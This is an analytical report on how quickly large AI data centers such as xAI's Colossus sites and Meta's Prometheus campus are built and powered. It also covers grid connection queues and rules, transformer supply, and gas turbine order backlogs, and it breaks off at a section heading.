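The fastest AI data centers have started running four to eight months after the first visible work on the site. Their builders began with an empty factory or warehouse, brought in their own gas turbines, and left much of the permitting and permanent equipment until later. Meta's fabric-covered halls in Ohio also went up quickly, but many then stood for months without electricity.

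### Colossus 1

xAI, the Musk company now called SpaceXAI, switched on its first Memphis cluster over the Labor Day weekend of 2024. It had 100,000 H100s, and Musk wrote that the job had taken 122 days "from start to finish", as Fortune (2024) reported.

The number is about right for the work on the site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the first construction, a new road, to April 24, 2024, the first 25,000 running chips to August 11, and the full 100,000 chips to September 2, 131 days after construction began. Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* says xAI deployed the GPUs in 19 days, which roughly fits the three weeks between Epoch's last two dates.

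xAI was so fast mainly because it didn't put up a building. Musk had heard that a new data center would take 18 to 24 months, according to Wikipedia's *Colossus (supercomputer)*, so the company looked for a vacant one and found a factory that Electrolux had opened in 2012. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, describe the cluster as built "from scratch", but the factory saved xAI the earthworks, foundations and shell. Those take 13 months in the example schedule in the previous section.

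Utilities also told xAI that it would wait years for enough power, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centers. xAI brought in mobile gas generators, which arrived in June 2024. By May 2025 it had installed 168 Tesla Megapacks, container-sized batteries. Batteries help because thousands of accelerators start and stop calculating together, so a cluster's power demand can jump faster than a turbine can follow.

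The 122 days leave out several things:

- **Chips.** An accelerator takes nearly seven months to get from fabrication into use, so most of the H100s were probably in production before work began in Memphis.
- **The search for a site.** Infrastructure Research's *The Factory That Changed Everything* claims that public records pointed to the project 187 days before xAI announced it on June 5, 2024. That would be early December 2023. The evidence is weak, because the newsletter's examples include a filing in DeSoto County, Mississippi, which looks like part of xAI's later project there.
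- **Air permits.** xAI ran as many as 35 turbines that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, said had no permits. It later removed 20 and got permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI*.
- **Permanent power and cooling.** The third substation looked nearly finished in September 2025, but satellite pictures first showed it connected to the building in February 2026. While xAI was replacing its first chillers with cooling towers in the fall of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that the site's usable compute fell by about a quarter for several weeks.

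xAI then doubled the cluster to about 200,000 GPUs in the same building. The company says this took about 92 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*, which would mean early December 2024. Epoch AI dates it to February 17, 2025, when xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. Both dates could be right if the first counts installed chips and the second counts chips in use.

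After the doubling, the site needed more power than the grid supplied. In May 2025 the local utility was providing 150 megawatts, but Epoch estimates that the site's computers could draw 278 megawatts, not counting cooling. The turbines were covering much of the difference.

### Colossus 2

xAI started its second Memphis site the same way, with a warehouse of about a million square feet built in 2023. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first land clearing beside it to February 28, 2025. The table gives Epoch's estimates, with the November figures from Epoch AI's latest directory.

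| Date | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| February 2027 (projected in August 2026) | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 |

The first three steps are better supported than most of Epoch's estimates. SpaceX gave chip counts and power for each phase in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, and Epoch checked these figures against the visible cooling equipment and turbines. The June step is the least certain of the three because the filing described it as the next phase of expansion.

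The site was built quickly, but more slowly than people expected at the time. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* relayed SemiAnalysis's view that xAI had reached 200 megawatts in six months and could reach a gigawatt three months later, while comparable projects took around 15 months. The six months seem to refer to installed cooling. Satellite pictures from early September 2025 showed enough chillers for 200 megawatts, but the turbines weren't fully connected, and Epoch dates the first running cluster to October, nearly eight months after work began. By Epoch's multipliers, the site passed a gigawatt of facility power between April and June 2026, which was 13 to 16 months after land clearing, compared with the nine SemiAnalysis had thought possible.

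### The turbines across the state line

In May 2026 Colossus 2 had no utility power. Its electricity came from trailer-mounted gas turbines that xAI had parked at the site of an old Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile across the state line. Epoch AI suggests that xAI chose Mississippi to get faster approval.

It did get fast approval. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality accepted that the turbines were "mobile" and "temporary", so they could run for up to 12 months without an air permit. The number of turbines grew quickly. In a lawsuit filed in April 2026, the NAACP counted at least 27, totaling 495 megawatts. Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May, totaling about 1.3 gigawatts. By October the dispute covered 69.

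The NAACP says the plant needed permits under the federal Clean Air Act before xAI built it. The NAACP estimates in its complaint that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold that Project Jupiter's developer tried to stay under in New Mexico. No court has ruled on that estimate. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

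Judge Debra Brown has since ruled against xAI's side twice. On October 19, she denied the Justice Department's request to dismiss the case, which was based partly on national security grounds, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). On October 30, she denied xAI's own request to dismiss it and found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* notes that she still hadn't decided whether to order a shutdown while the case continues. The state regulator says the ruling doesn't bind it, and xAI can appeal.

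The company had already promised to replace the temporary turbines. At the end of July it said removing them all would take a year (Campbell, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*, 2026). It shut off the first 11 by August 31 (SuperTalk Mississippi, *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center*, 2026). But the permanent turbines are late, and the state has allowed some of the temporary ones to run for another five months.

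The permanent plant has a stronger legal position. Mississippi approved 41 turbines in March 2026, and its permit board upheld the decision after a hearing on November 9 and 10, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026). But the plant's capacity is about 1.2 gigawatts, while Epoch's November estimate of IT power implies peak facility power of 1.5 gigawatts or more. SpaceXAI will need a grid connection or more turbines to run the whole site at full load, and it has ordered another 1.9 gigawatts of large turbines.

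Penalties have been tiny compared with the value of the time saved. SpaceXAI also began building in Southaven without stormwater permits, and it told investors that fines could reach $6.1 million, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. Anthropic's rent for its share of the two Colossus sites is about $41 million a day at the full rate, so those fines would equal less than four hours of rent. A court order to switch off the turbines would cost far more.

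### Meta's tents in Ohio

Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, is a mix of ordinary data centers, halls leased from other companies, and long tents full of servers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he didn't want to spend four years on concrete buildings, according to Fast Company. In *Meta is building AI data centers in tents and isn't slowing down*, Tom's Hardware traced some of Meta's time-saving measures to xAI.

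A tent is an aluminum frame covered in waterproof fabric, with power and cooling equipment that arrives in prefabricated modules. Most cover about 125,000 square feet. Michael Thomas, Cleanview's founder, says the first five conventional buildings at the campus took two to three years to build and the tents took only months, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta is so starved for AI compute that it's building giant chip-filled* (2026). That comparison is fair for the structures but misleading about when the compute became usable.

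Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) gives these steps, as revised in October 2026:

| Date | What is running | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One conventional building | 76 MW | 87,000 |
| January 2026 | Six conventional buildings | 368 MW | 419,000 |
| August 2026 | The same, plus four tents | 471 MW | 536,000 |
| November 2026 (projected) | The same, plus eight more tents | 676 MW | 770,000 |
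| July 2028 (projected) | The whole campus | 1,022 MW | 1,164,000 |

Epoch's directory now lists the November figures as current. They match the October projection exactly, so they may not reflect any new observation.

In the northern part of the campus, Meta put up tents faster than it got their gas plant running. Satellite pictures from June 1, 2025, show Meta clearing the land. One tent had a roof by mid-October, less than five months later, and five had roofs by January 2026. But each group of six tents depends on its own gas plant, and drone video from August 19, 2026, showed no turbines running at the northern one. If that plant started in November, the first northern tents took about 18 months from land clearing to operation, compared with 16 months for the first seven conventional buildings to open at New Carlisle.

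Epoch used infrared video to see which tents in the southern group were running. On August 31, four of the six were venting hot air, and about 69% of the adjacent gas plant's 200 megawatts was in use. A third group looked finished at the time, but its power plant isn't due until the third quarter of 2028. Epoch calls its date for those tents conservative.

Meta gave up some reliability to build faster. The tents have no backup diesel generators, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026). The southern gas plant has batteries beside it, but a long failure of the plant would stop the tents it powers. An outage matters less for training, which can resume from its last checkpoint, than for a service with users waiting for answers.

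The tents' durability and cooling are harder to judge. The oldest roofs are only about a year old, so nobody has seen how the fabric holds up over many winters. A hall that lasts only ten years might still be good value, because its first chips will be obsolete well before then. Epoch lists the campus's cooling type as unknown. A prefabricated system sized closely to its servers would leave little margin for a heat wave or a hotter generation of chips.

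### The record for the largest site

In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the compute at the world's largest AI data center had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the largest site's compute at each date. When it randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, most of the fits fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling every five to ten months.

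Prometheus held the record twice in that series, with 490,000 H100-equivalents in February 2026 and 760,000 in May. Epoch's October revision puts the campus at 419,000 on both dates, apparently because the earlier estimates counted tents that had no power yet. Without those two entries, and with Epoch's later figures for Colossus 2, the series looks like this:

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
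|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 471,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 686,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

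From September 2024 to November 2026 the record grew almost 15-fold, still doubling every seven months. Part of that growth came from better chips. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for IT power had doubled only every ten months. The difference between the two rates implies that compute per megawatt at record sites rose roughly 40% a year.

Epoch also projected in June that no site would have clearly more compute than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. So far this looks right. Colossus 2 has kept growing, and in November it had about 45% more compute than Abilene, the second-largest site. Google's Goodnight site, projected in June to reach 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, would be only about 10% ahead of Colossus 2 if SpaceXAI finishes its current plans.

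The second half of the forecast looks weaker. Epoch expected the record to return to its trend in late 2027 or early 2028, when the QTS Cedar Rapids site in Iowa and Meta's Hyperion should be complete. In October it cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.67 million to 2.25 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *AI data centers updates*, 2026). That is about half of the 4.6 million or so that the record would reach by November 2027 if it doubled every seven months. Hyperion would have to make up much of the difference.

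### Which savings others can copy

| Site | What was there before | First power source | Months from first work to first compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Factory | Mobile gas generators and grid | 4 |
| Colossus 2 | Warehouse | Mobile gas turbines | 8 |
| New Carlisle | Farmland | Grid | 16 |
| Prometheus, northern tents | Cleared land | Dedicated gas plant | 18 (projected) |

Reusing a building saves a lot of time, but few buildings are suitable. A developer needs a very large empty one on industrial land, with room for cooling equipment and a source of power nearby. xAI has found three around Memphis, including another warehouse in Southaven. A company that needs dozens of gigawatt campuses will have to build most of them from the ground up, and New Carlisle is a more realistic model for those.

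Developers can use tents and prefabricated modules almost anywhere, but these shorten a project only if the building would otherwise have been finished last. At Prometheus, the power plants were finished after the buildings.

On-site power has been the most influential of xAI's methods, and Cleanview says it inspired many other companies. The version that relied on the mobile exemption will be harder to repeat. The Environmental Protection Agency had already taken the opposite view in January 2026, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit Against Data*. Brown's ruling also gives opponents elsewhere an argument, although other courts don't have to follow it. Project Jupiter sought permits before building its gas plants and may open years late. xAI's approach was faster because Mississippi let the turbines run before they were permitted, and developers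 can't count on other regulators to do the same.

Much of the speed behind these records also came from getting scarce equipment that other data centers could have used. SpaceXAI's projects account for about 1,140 megawatts, or 67%, of the order book of Solaris, which rents it most of its turbines. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines and related equipment. Some turbines may become available to other builders as the trailers leave Southaven. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that SpaceX has also begun making turbine blades itself, which could eventually add to supply.

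Competition for workers and equipment has also grown. Cleanview's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* reports that US spending on building data centers tripled in three years, from $13.8 billion to $41.2 billion a year. Nearly all other construction slowed over the same period, which probably freed some general builders for data centers but probably did much less to increase the supply of turbines.

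## Grid connections and transformers

Connecting a large data center to the US grid can take about two to seven years. Studies take up part of the wait, but building lines and substations usually takes longer. A company can get one site connected sooner by choosing a good location or accepting power interruptions. Connecting many more sites across a region also requires more power plants, which have their own long waits.

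### From application to power

A customer starts by telling the local utility how much power it wants, where, and by what date. It helps to ask before buying land, as Amazon did when it asked utilities to suggest locations.

The utility then carries out a load study. Engineers add the new site to a computer model of the grid and look for lines or transformers that would overload, including when another line has failed. Large users normally get firm service, so the utility must be able to meet their expected demand in every hour of the year. If the existing grid can't do that, the study lists the necessary upgrades.

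After the utility and the data center developer agree on who pays, the utility gets permits, orders equipment and builds the grid upgrades. The data center also needs its own substation. The last step is energisation, when the utility tests the protective equipment and switches on the supply, often in phases as buildings open.

Construction is often the longest step in connecting to the grid, according to *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report. The report gives the example of American Transmission Company, which owns power lines in the upper Midwest. The company expects planning and studies to take 6 to 18 months and any job that extends a line to take another 18 to 60, for a total of 24 to 78 months. Cutting planning and studies to three months would reduce the total to 21 to 63 months, a saving of only an eighth to a fifth.

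Kahrl and Frick list 41 possible remedies, including letting customers build some of the grid facilities themselves to speed up construction. They found no broad effort to work out how to shorten construction times.

### Waiting times in PJM and Texas

PJM Interconnection runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., including northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. Dominion Energy, northern Virginia's main utility, said in 2024 that large connections would take one to three years longer than the usual three to four (Axios, 2024). The longer wait applied only to new requests above 100 megawatts, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups*. The estimate is two years old, but PJM's power supply has become tighter since then.

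Most of Texas has a separate grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). Developers there have had no dependable connection date since August 2026, when the governor paused approvals.

Power plants and batteries also wait three to four years for a grid connection in the parts of PJM and ERCOT where data center demand is growing, according to Carbon Direct's *AI Meets the Grid* (2026). A data center in an area with no spare generation may have to wait until they are connected.

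### Dropouts and speculative requests

When a utility studies a connection request, it usually has to assume that the projects ahead in the queue will be built. If one drops out, the modeled power flows change, and a later project may need different upgrades or none. Withdrawals also change how much each remaining project pays. If three data centers split a $90 million upgrade equally, each pays $30 million. If one leaves, the other two owe $45 million each, which may persuade another to leave. Engineers have to redo the study after each withdrawal.

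Grid operators can limit these restudies by assessing projects in batches. ERCOT planned to do this for the first time in 2026, in a study called Batch Zero.

Speculative requests make the problem worse. A developer that doesn't know which site will get power first has a reason to apply for several and build at one. An early place in the queue is also valuable to a developer that hopes to sell the site.

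Deposits deter some speculative connection requests. Texas required most large users to post $50,000 per megawatt by July 24 to join Batch Zero, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections*. For a gigawatt AI data center, that is $50 million, less than 0.2% of the roughly $32 billion the project costs by Epoch AI's figures.

Under draft Texas rules, a project that withdraws would pay the utility's costs so far and get back only 20% of the remaining deposit, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Small refunds discourage speculators from joining the queue, but they also give those already in it less reason to leave. Regulators may allow larger refunds in response to objections.

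### The Texas queue and the 2026 pause

On July 29, 2026, ERCOT told the Texas senate that large users had requested 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centers. Demand on its whole grid had peaked at a record 91 gigawatts a week earlier. Requests totaled just 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024, according to Clean Power Press (2026), a site with no named authors. If all the requested data centers were built for AI, they would cost almost $14 trillion at Epoch's rate per gigawatt. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) quotes Thomas Gleeson, chair of the Public Utility Commission, as saying in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

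Texas had already tried to screen out weak projects with Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025. Users of 75 megawatts or more must show control of a site, make financial commitments and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. The law doesn't require them to disclose duplicate requests in other states.

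On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue and said that none could advance until the audit was finished. ERCOT halted Batch Zero. Developers had to report their owners, tax breaks, power and water use, and effects on neighbors. National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* points out that the order set no standard for passing. Even a well-funded developer therefore could not know whether its answers were good enough.

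Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits on September 21. The state's environmental agency resumed normal reviews on November 16, before the audit was complete. It appears to have issued its first permit after that to a $24 billion SpaceX project. ERCOT had said that the Batch Zero study would wait for the full audit, so projects that needed the study had apparently lost at least four months by early December.

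By December 3, ERCOT had answers from 95% of the projects in the audit. It planned to finish by December 10 and present the findings to the commission on December 17, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Only six of more than 400 projects had agreed to publish their individual answers.

The uncertainty may outlast the audit, because Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19, has promised a moratorium of her own. But the 2026 pause didn't stop projects that were already well advanced. Oracle reported in September that six of the eight buildings at Abilene had been delivered, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around November 1, although Oracle hasn't confirmed this.

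The pause also gave developers another reason to generate their own power, since a site that doesn't connect through ERCOT may be exempt.

### What transformers do and why they take so long

Transformers change the voltage of electricity, and high voltages waste less power over long distances. For the same power P, a higher voltage V means a lower current I, and the heat lost in a wire with resistance R depends on the square of the current:

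P = V × I

heat loss = I² × R

Raising the voltage tenfold cuts the current to a tenth and the loss in the same wire to a hundredth. (Real power lines use three-phase current, which adds a constant to the first formula but doesn't change the comparison.)

A generator step-up transformer raises the voltage of the power leaving a power plant. A large power transformer at the data center's substation lowers it, and smaller ones near the computers lower it further. To run safely, a site also needs switchgear to cut off faulty circuits.

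Manufacturers design most large transformers for a particular substation, with its own voltages, power rating and space limits. The core is made of thin sheets of electrical steel, an alloy that loses little energy as its magnetic field reverses many times a second. Skilled workers wind insulated copper around the core. The factory then dries the insulation, fills the tank with oil and tests the transformer at high voltage. If the transformer fails, the factory may have to take it apart. Few plants can lift and test the largest units, and a new plant would need trained winders as well as machinery.

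Knuhtsen and colleagues found that most critical data center equipment takes over a year to arrive. Whether a transformer delays the project depends on what else the site needs. If the utility needs five years to extend a line, even a slow transformer will arrive in time. If the site is beside a line with spare capacity, the transformer may be the main delay.

Ordering early is hard because the load study helps determine which transformer the site needs. A utility could buy common designs before it knows who will use them, and Kahrl and Frick include buying equipment in advance among their remedies. Other customers may end up paying for equipment that sits in storage, although a common design is easier to use elsewhere.

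Ordering transformers in advance helps the utility that does it, but it doesn't make factories produce them faster. Data centers also compete for transformers with the power plants needed to supply their electricity. Every new plant that feeds the high-voltage grid needs a step-up transformer, and the gas capacity proposed in US connection queues rose nearly 68% in a year, according to S&P Global (2026).

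### New rules for large users

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates six regional grid operators, including PJM but not ERCOT. On June 18, 2026, FERC gave each of them 60 days to justify its rules for large users or propose new ones. FERC wants faster studies, clearer costs and new services for customers that can reduce their demand.

The U.S. aims to handle grid connection requests within 90 days, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. acts to accelerate power grid hook-ups for AI data centers*. This could save a developer a year or more of studies, but it wouldn't speed up the construction of power lines.

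Information on the main federal decisions below comes from Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026), National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* and T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. SPP is the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States.

| Date | Operator | Change | FERC's decision |
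|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | PJM | New services for users beside a power plant that limit what they take from the grid | Ordered |
| January 2026 | SPP | Process to support connection decisions within 90 days | Accepted |
| June 2026 | SPP | Interruptible service for up to seven years while upgrades are built | Approved |
| June 2026 | PJM | Fast track for up to 10 large power projects a year, until the end of 2027 | Approved |
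| September 2026 | PJM | One-time purchase of new generating capacity | Accepted, but suspended until February 28, 2027 |
| October 2026 | PJM | Register of users of 50 megawatts or more | Approved |
| October 2026 | PJM | Connection without matching new capacity for users that accept interruption | Rejected |

FERC's October rejection most affects data centers that want to connect early. PJM would have let them connect without bringing new generation if they agreed to cut their power use before a grid emergency. FERC found that the plan would interfere with states' authority over retail customers and appeared to discriminate against large users. States decide which customers lose power first in an emergency, as FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* explains. PJM may be able to get a similar result by working with the states, but it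 would have to deal with many governments instead of one.

### Connecting sooner by accepting interruptions

Grid planners build for the hours of highest demand, which leaves much of the system with spare capacity at other times. Suppose a region can supply 100 gigawatts and its existing demand exceeds 95 gigawatts for only 100 hours a year. Adding 5 gigawatts of data centers with firm service would require new plants or lines. If the data centers cut back during those 100 hours, the region could supply them with its existing plants and lines.

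The cut needed in any hour is

cut = max(0, D + F − C)

where D is existing demand, F is the flexible data centers' full demand and C is what the grid can supply. If the cuts average half of F over the 100 hours, the data centers lose the equivalent of 50 hours at full power, or about 0.6% of the year.

This is a good deal for a company in a hurry. Opening one year earlier would give a site 8,760 more hours, while shutting down completely for 100 hours in each of the seven years that SPP allows would take away only 700. Training can be interrupted without much harm, and a site that serves users could switch to backup generators if its air permit allows.

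However, the calculation assumes that the spare capacity is near the data center, because a full local line can't carry more power even when plants elsewhere are idle. The benefit also shrinks as more users rely on it. With 10 gigawatts of flexible data centers in the example, cuts would begin whenever existing demand passed 90 gigawatts, which would happen in more hours of the year.

Low demand doesn't guarantee spare supply either. In October 2026, PJM issued an alert when unusually warm weather coincided with planned maintenance at power plants. The energy department issued an emergency order allowing PJM to call on backup generators as a last resort. A data center that expected interruptions only on the hottest summer days could have been unprepared.

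Texas makes new large users accept interruptions without offering earlier connection in return. When the grid is so short of power that ordinary customers are losing theirs too, Senate Bill 6 requires utilities to cut power to non-critical large users that connected after 2025.

### Delays at one site and shortages across a region

A missing line or transformer can delay a single data center even if the region has plenty of power. A shortage of generation limits how much demand data centers across the region can add, and a faster grid connection queue doesn't fix the shortage.

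The grid operator PJM's July 2026 auction for 2028/29 secured 6,831 megawatts less power capacity than PJM needs for reliable supply. PJM expects data center demand to grow by up to about 30 gigawatts between 2025 and 2030. A company that gets connected first without adding generation leaves less power capacity for the others.

The one-time purchase that FERC suspended would cover up to 6,831 megawatts. At its maximum average price of $555 per megawatt per day, it would cost about $1.4 billion a year, less than a twentieth of the cost of building a one-gigawatt AI data center. AI companies could easily afford that, but the new capacity doesn't have to be running until 2032/33.

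PJM's fast track could help sooner because its projects must start operating within three years. Each must be at least 250 megawatts, so ten projects of the minimum size would add 2.5 gigawatts. PJM would need almost three years' worth of projects that size to make up the July shortfall, though larger plants would do so faster.

In June 2026, power projects totaling 1,740 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the grid across the United States, according to S&P Global. Many of them will never be built, like many of the data centers proposed in Texas.

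## Gas turbines and other on-site power

A company that can't wait years for a grid connection can build a power plant beside its data center. Money helps more here than at most other steps, because generators cost little compared with the computers they power. But manufacturers have already sold most of the large gas turbines they can build over the next few years, so a rich AI company often gets a turbine ahead of another customer instead of increasing the total number built.

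### Why data centers generate their own power

Companies generate power on site mainly to avoid waiting for a grid connection, which can take two to seven years, while the first buildings of a data center often take less than two. Some use on-site generation only until the grid connection is ready, then keep the generators as backup. Others plan to run on their own plant permanently, which also means they don't have to ask a grid operator for firm service.

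A data center without a grid connection has to own all the spare generators it needs to cover outages. On the grid, thousands of customers share the cost of spare power plants, so each pays for only a small part of them.

### The main types of generator

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it, and uses the hot exhaust to spin blades that drive a generator. Heavy-duty turbines are the large ones made for power plants, and those in Mitsubishi's backlog average about 440 megawatts each. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust also boils water for a steam turbine, so the plant gets much more electricity from the same gas.

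Aeroderivative turbines are adapted jet engines that produce tens of megawatts each. Piston engines are smaller and work much like a ship's engine. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

The efficiencies in the table are rough values for new equipment, and the cost comparisons are approximate.

| Source | Delivery and installation | Capital cost | Efficiency | Reliability |
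|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty turbine | New orders often ship in 2028–2031, then need up to 18 months on site | Low for the turbine alone, much higher for a combined-cycle plant | About 40% alone, 60% with steam | One failure can remove hundreds of megawatts |
| Aircraft-derived turbine | Can ship about two years sooner, then needs about 6 months on site | About $1,800 per kW (an analyst's estimate) | 35–42% | Smaller units make spares cheaper, and crews can swap the engine |
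| Piston engine | Usually sooner than a heavy turbine | Similar to an aircraft-derived turbine | 40–50% | Many small units, with frequent maintenance |
| Fuel cell | Quick if the factory has capacity, because modules arrive assembled | Usually higher than turbines or engines | 50–60% when new | Few moving parts, but the cells wear out |
| Solar with batteries | Equipment arrives quickly, but the site needs a lot of land | High for steady power, with no fuel to buy | Uses no fuel | Needs backup for long cloudy periods |

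Scott Strazik, chief executive of the American manufacturer GE Vernova (2026), gave the example of an aeroderivative turbine that ships 24 months before a heavy-duty one. The smaller turbine also needs about 12 months less work on site, so it starts running about three years earlier. Customers use it for their first power while they find a construction contractor for the larger plant.

Medium-sized turbines are a compromise. In July 2026 the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo announced that the developer Pacifico Energy had ordered eight for a data center project in Texas. Ansaldo rates each at 78 megawatts and 36.9% efficiency, and plans to deliver the first in 2027 (Power Magazine, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market as Equipment Crunch Widens*, 2026).

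Low efficiency is a smaller problem for an AI company than for an ordinary power producer. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, the fuel to generate a gigawatt all year costs about $325 million at 36.9% efficiency and $200 million at 60%. The $125 million annual difference is under half a percent of what the data center cost to build. The bigger problems are that the extra gas requires a larger pipeline and more pollution control.

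Fuel cells avoid much of this pollution, but how long they last is uncertain. Strazik called this the fundamental question for fuel cells generally, and GE Vernova is spending 2026 and part of 2027 testing the durability of its own before offering them widely. The company has an interest in raising doubts about competitors' products already on sale, but it is holding back its own over the same concern.

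Solar panels at a good site average about a quarter of their maximum output, so a steady gigawatt would need at least 4 gigawatts of panels, plus enough batteries for the night. Most developers add solar to a gas plant instead. Pacifico's GW Ranch project in Texas has a permit for 7.65 gigawatts of gas generation and plans for at most 0.75 gigawatts of solar, which would average about 0.19 gigawatts.

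### GE Vernova's order book

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's heavy-duty turbines. GE Vernova reports both firm orders, which go into its backlog, and slot reservations, which hold a place in the factory's schedule for customers who may not yet have a builder or a fuel supply. It says customers with reservations have often paid a deposit of 20 to 25% of the turbine contract.

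At $1,800 per kilowatt, the reservation deposit would be $360,000 to $450,000 per megawatt, compared with the $50,000 that Texas asked of most large users. Reservations are therefore much better evidence of demand than requests to connect to the grid.

The total has nearly doubled in a year. GE Vernova (2025) reported 62 gigawatts for the third quarter of 2025, and its later releases and calls give the figures up to June 2026.

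| Date | Firm orders | Slot reservations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 33 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |
| December 2025 | 40 GW | 43 GW | 83 GW |
| March 2026 | 44 GW | 56 GW | 100 GW |
| June 2026 | 53 GW | 63 GW | 116 GW |
| September 2026 | – | – | 122 GW |
| December 2026 (company forecast) | – | – | at least 130 GW |

Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026) gives the September 2026 total, and dpa-AFX (2026) quotes Strazik's forecast for December. In January, GE Vernova expected about 100 gigawatts for 2026, and it reached that level by the end of March.

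New business may have slowed in the third quarter. GE Vernova signed 21 gigawatts of agreements in the first quarter and 20 in the second. If it shipped the 5 gigawatts it planned for the third, the rise in its outstanding agreements from 116 to 122 gigawatts means it signed only about 11. One quarter isn't much evidence, and customers now have to commit to turbines that arrive in five years.

The company's factories reached an annual rate of 20 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026. It plans 24 gigawatts in 2028 and 30 in 2030. Dividing the June total by the current rate gives

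116 GW ÷ 20 GW a year = 5.8 years.

This calculation ignores the planned growth in output. If GE Vernova makes 10 gigawatts in the second half of 2026, 20 in 2027, 24 in each of the next two years and 30 in 2030, the total would be 108 gigawatts. The June commitments would then fill its factories until early 2031, a little under five years. The company said in July that it was mostly sold out through 2030 and would sell more than half of its 2031 slots by the end of 2026. Turbines that ship in 2030 or 2031 may not enter service until 2032 or 2033.

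Data centers account for about 20% of the total, or 23 gigawatts in June. The share of turbines that will power AI is probably higher, because a utility that buys a turbine to supply a new data center may count as a traditional customer.

### Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi

Siemens Energy had 95 gigawatts of commitments at the end of June 2026, of which 69 were firm orders. It expected to ship 15 to 16 gigawatts in its fiscal year, so the commitments equal about six years of output at that rate. New customers may not have to wait that long, because the company's output is growing and some customers had presumably reserved later slots while earlier ones were still free. EUCI (2026) gives a waiting time of about three years. In the spring, S&P Global reported that Siemens Energy was "booked out" until fiscal 2028 and that its slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly.

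Data centers are only part of the demand for Siemens Energy's turbines. Data center operators and buyers in the Middle East together placed about half of its turbine orders in the June quarter, according to Euronext. Chief executive Christian Bruch calls conventional power the main source of growth.

Mitsubishi had a backlog of 80 large turbines, totaling 35 gigawatts, in June 2026, up from 23 gigawatts a year earlier. It plans to fill that quarter's orders between 2028 and 2030, according to Utility Dive. Customers still negotiating would typically get their turbines in 2030 or 2031.

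Power Magazine counts about 247 gigawatts of commitments worldwide across these three manufacturers and Ansaldo's Texas order. The total is rough because Mitsubishi's figure covers only large turbines and excludes slot reservations.

### Why turbine makers expand slowly

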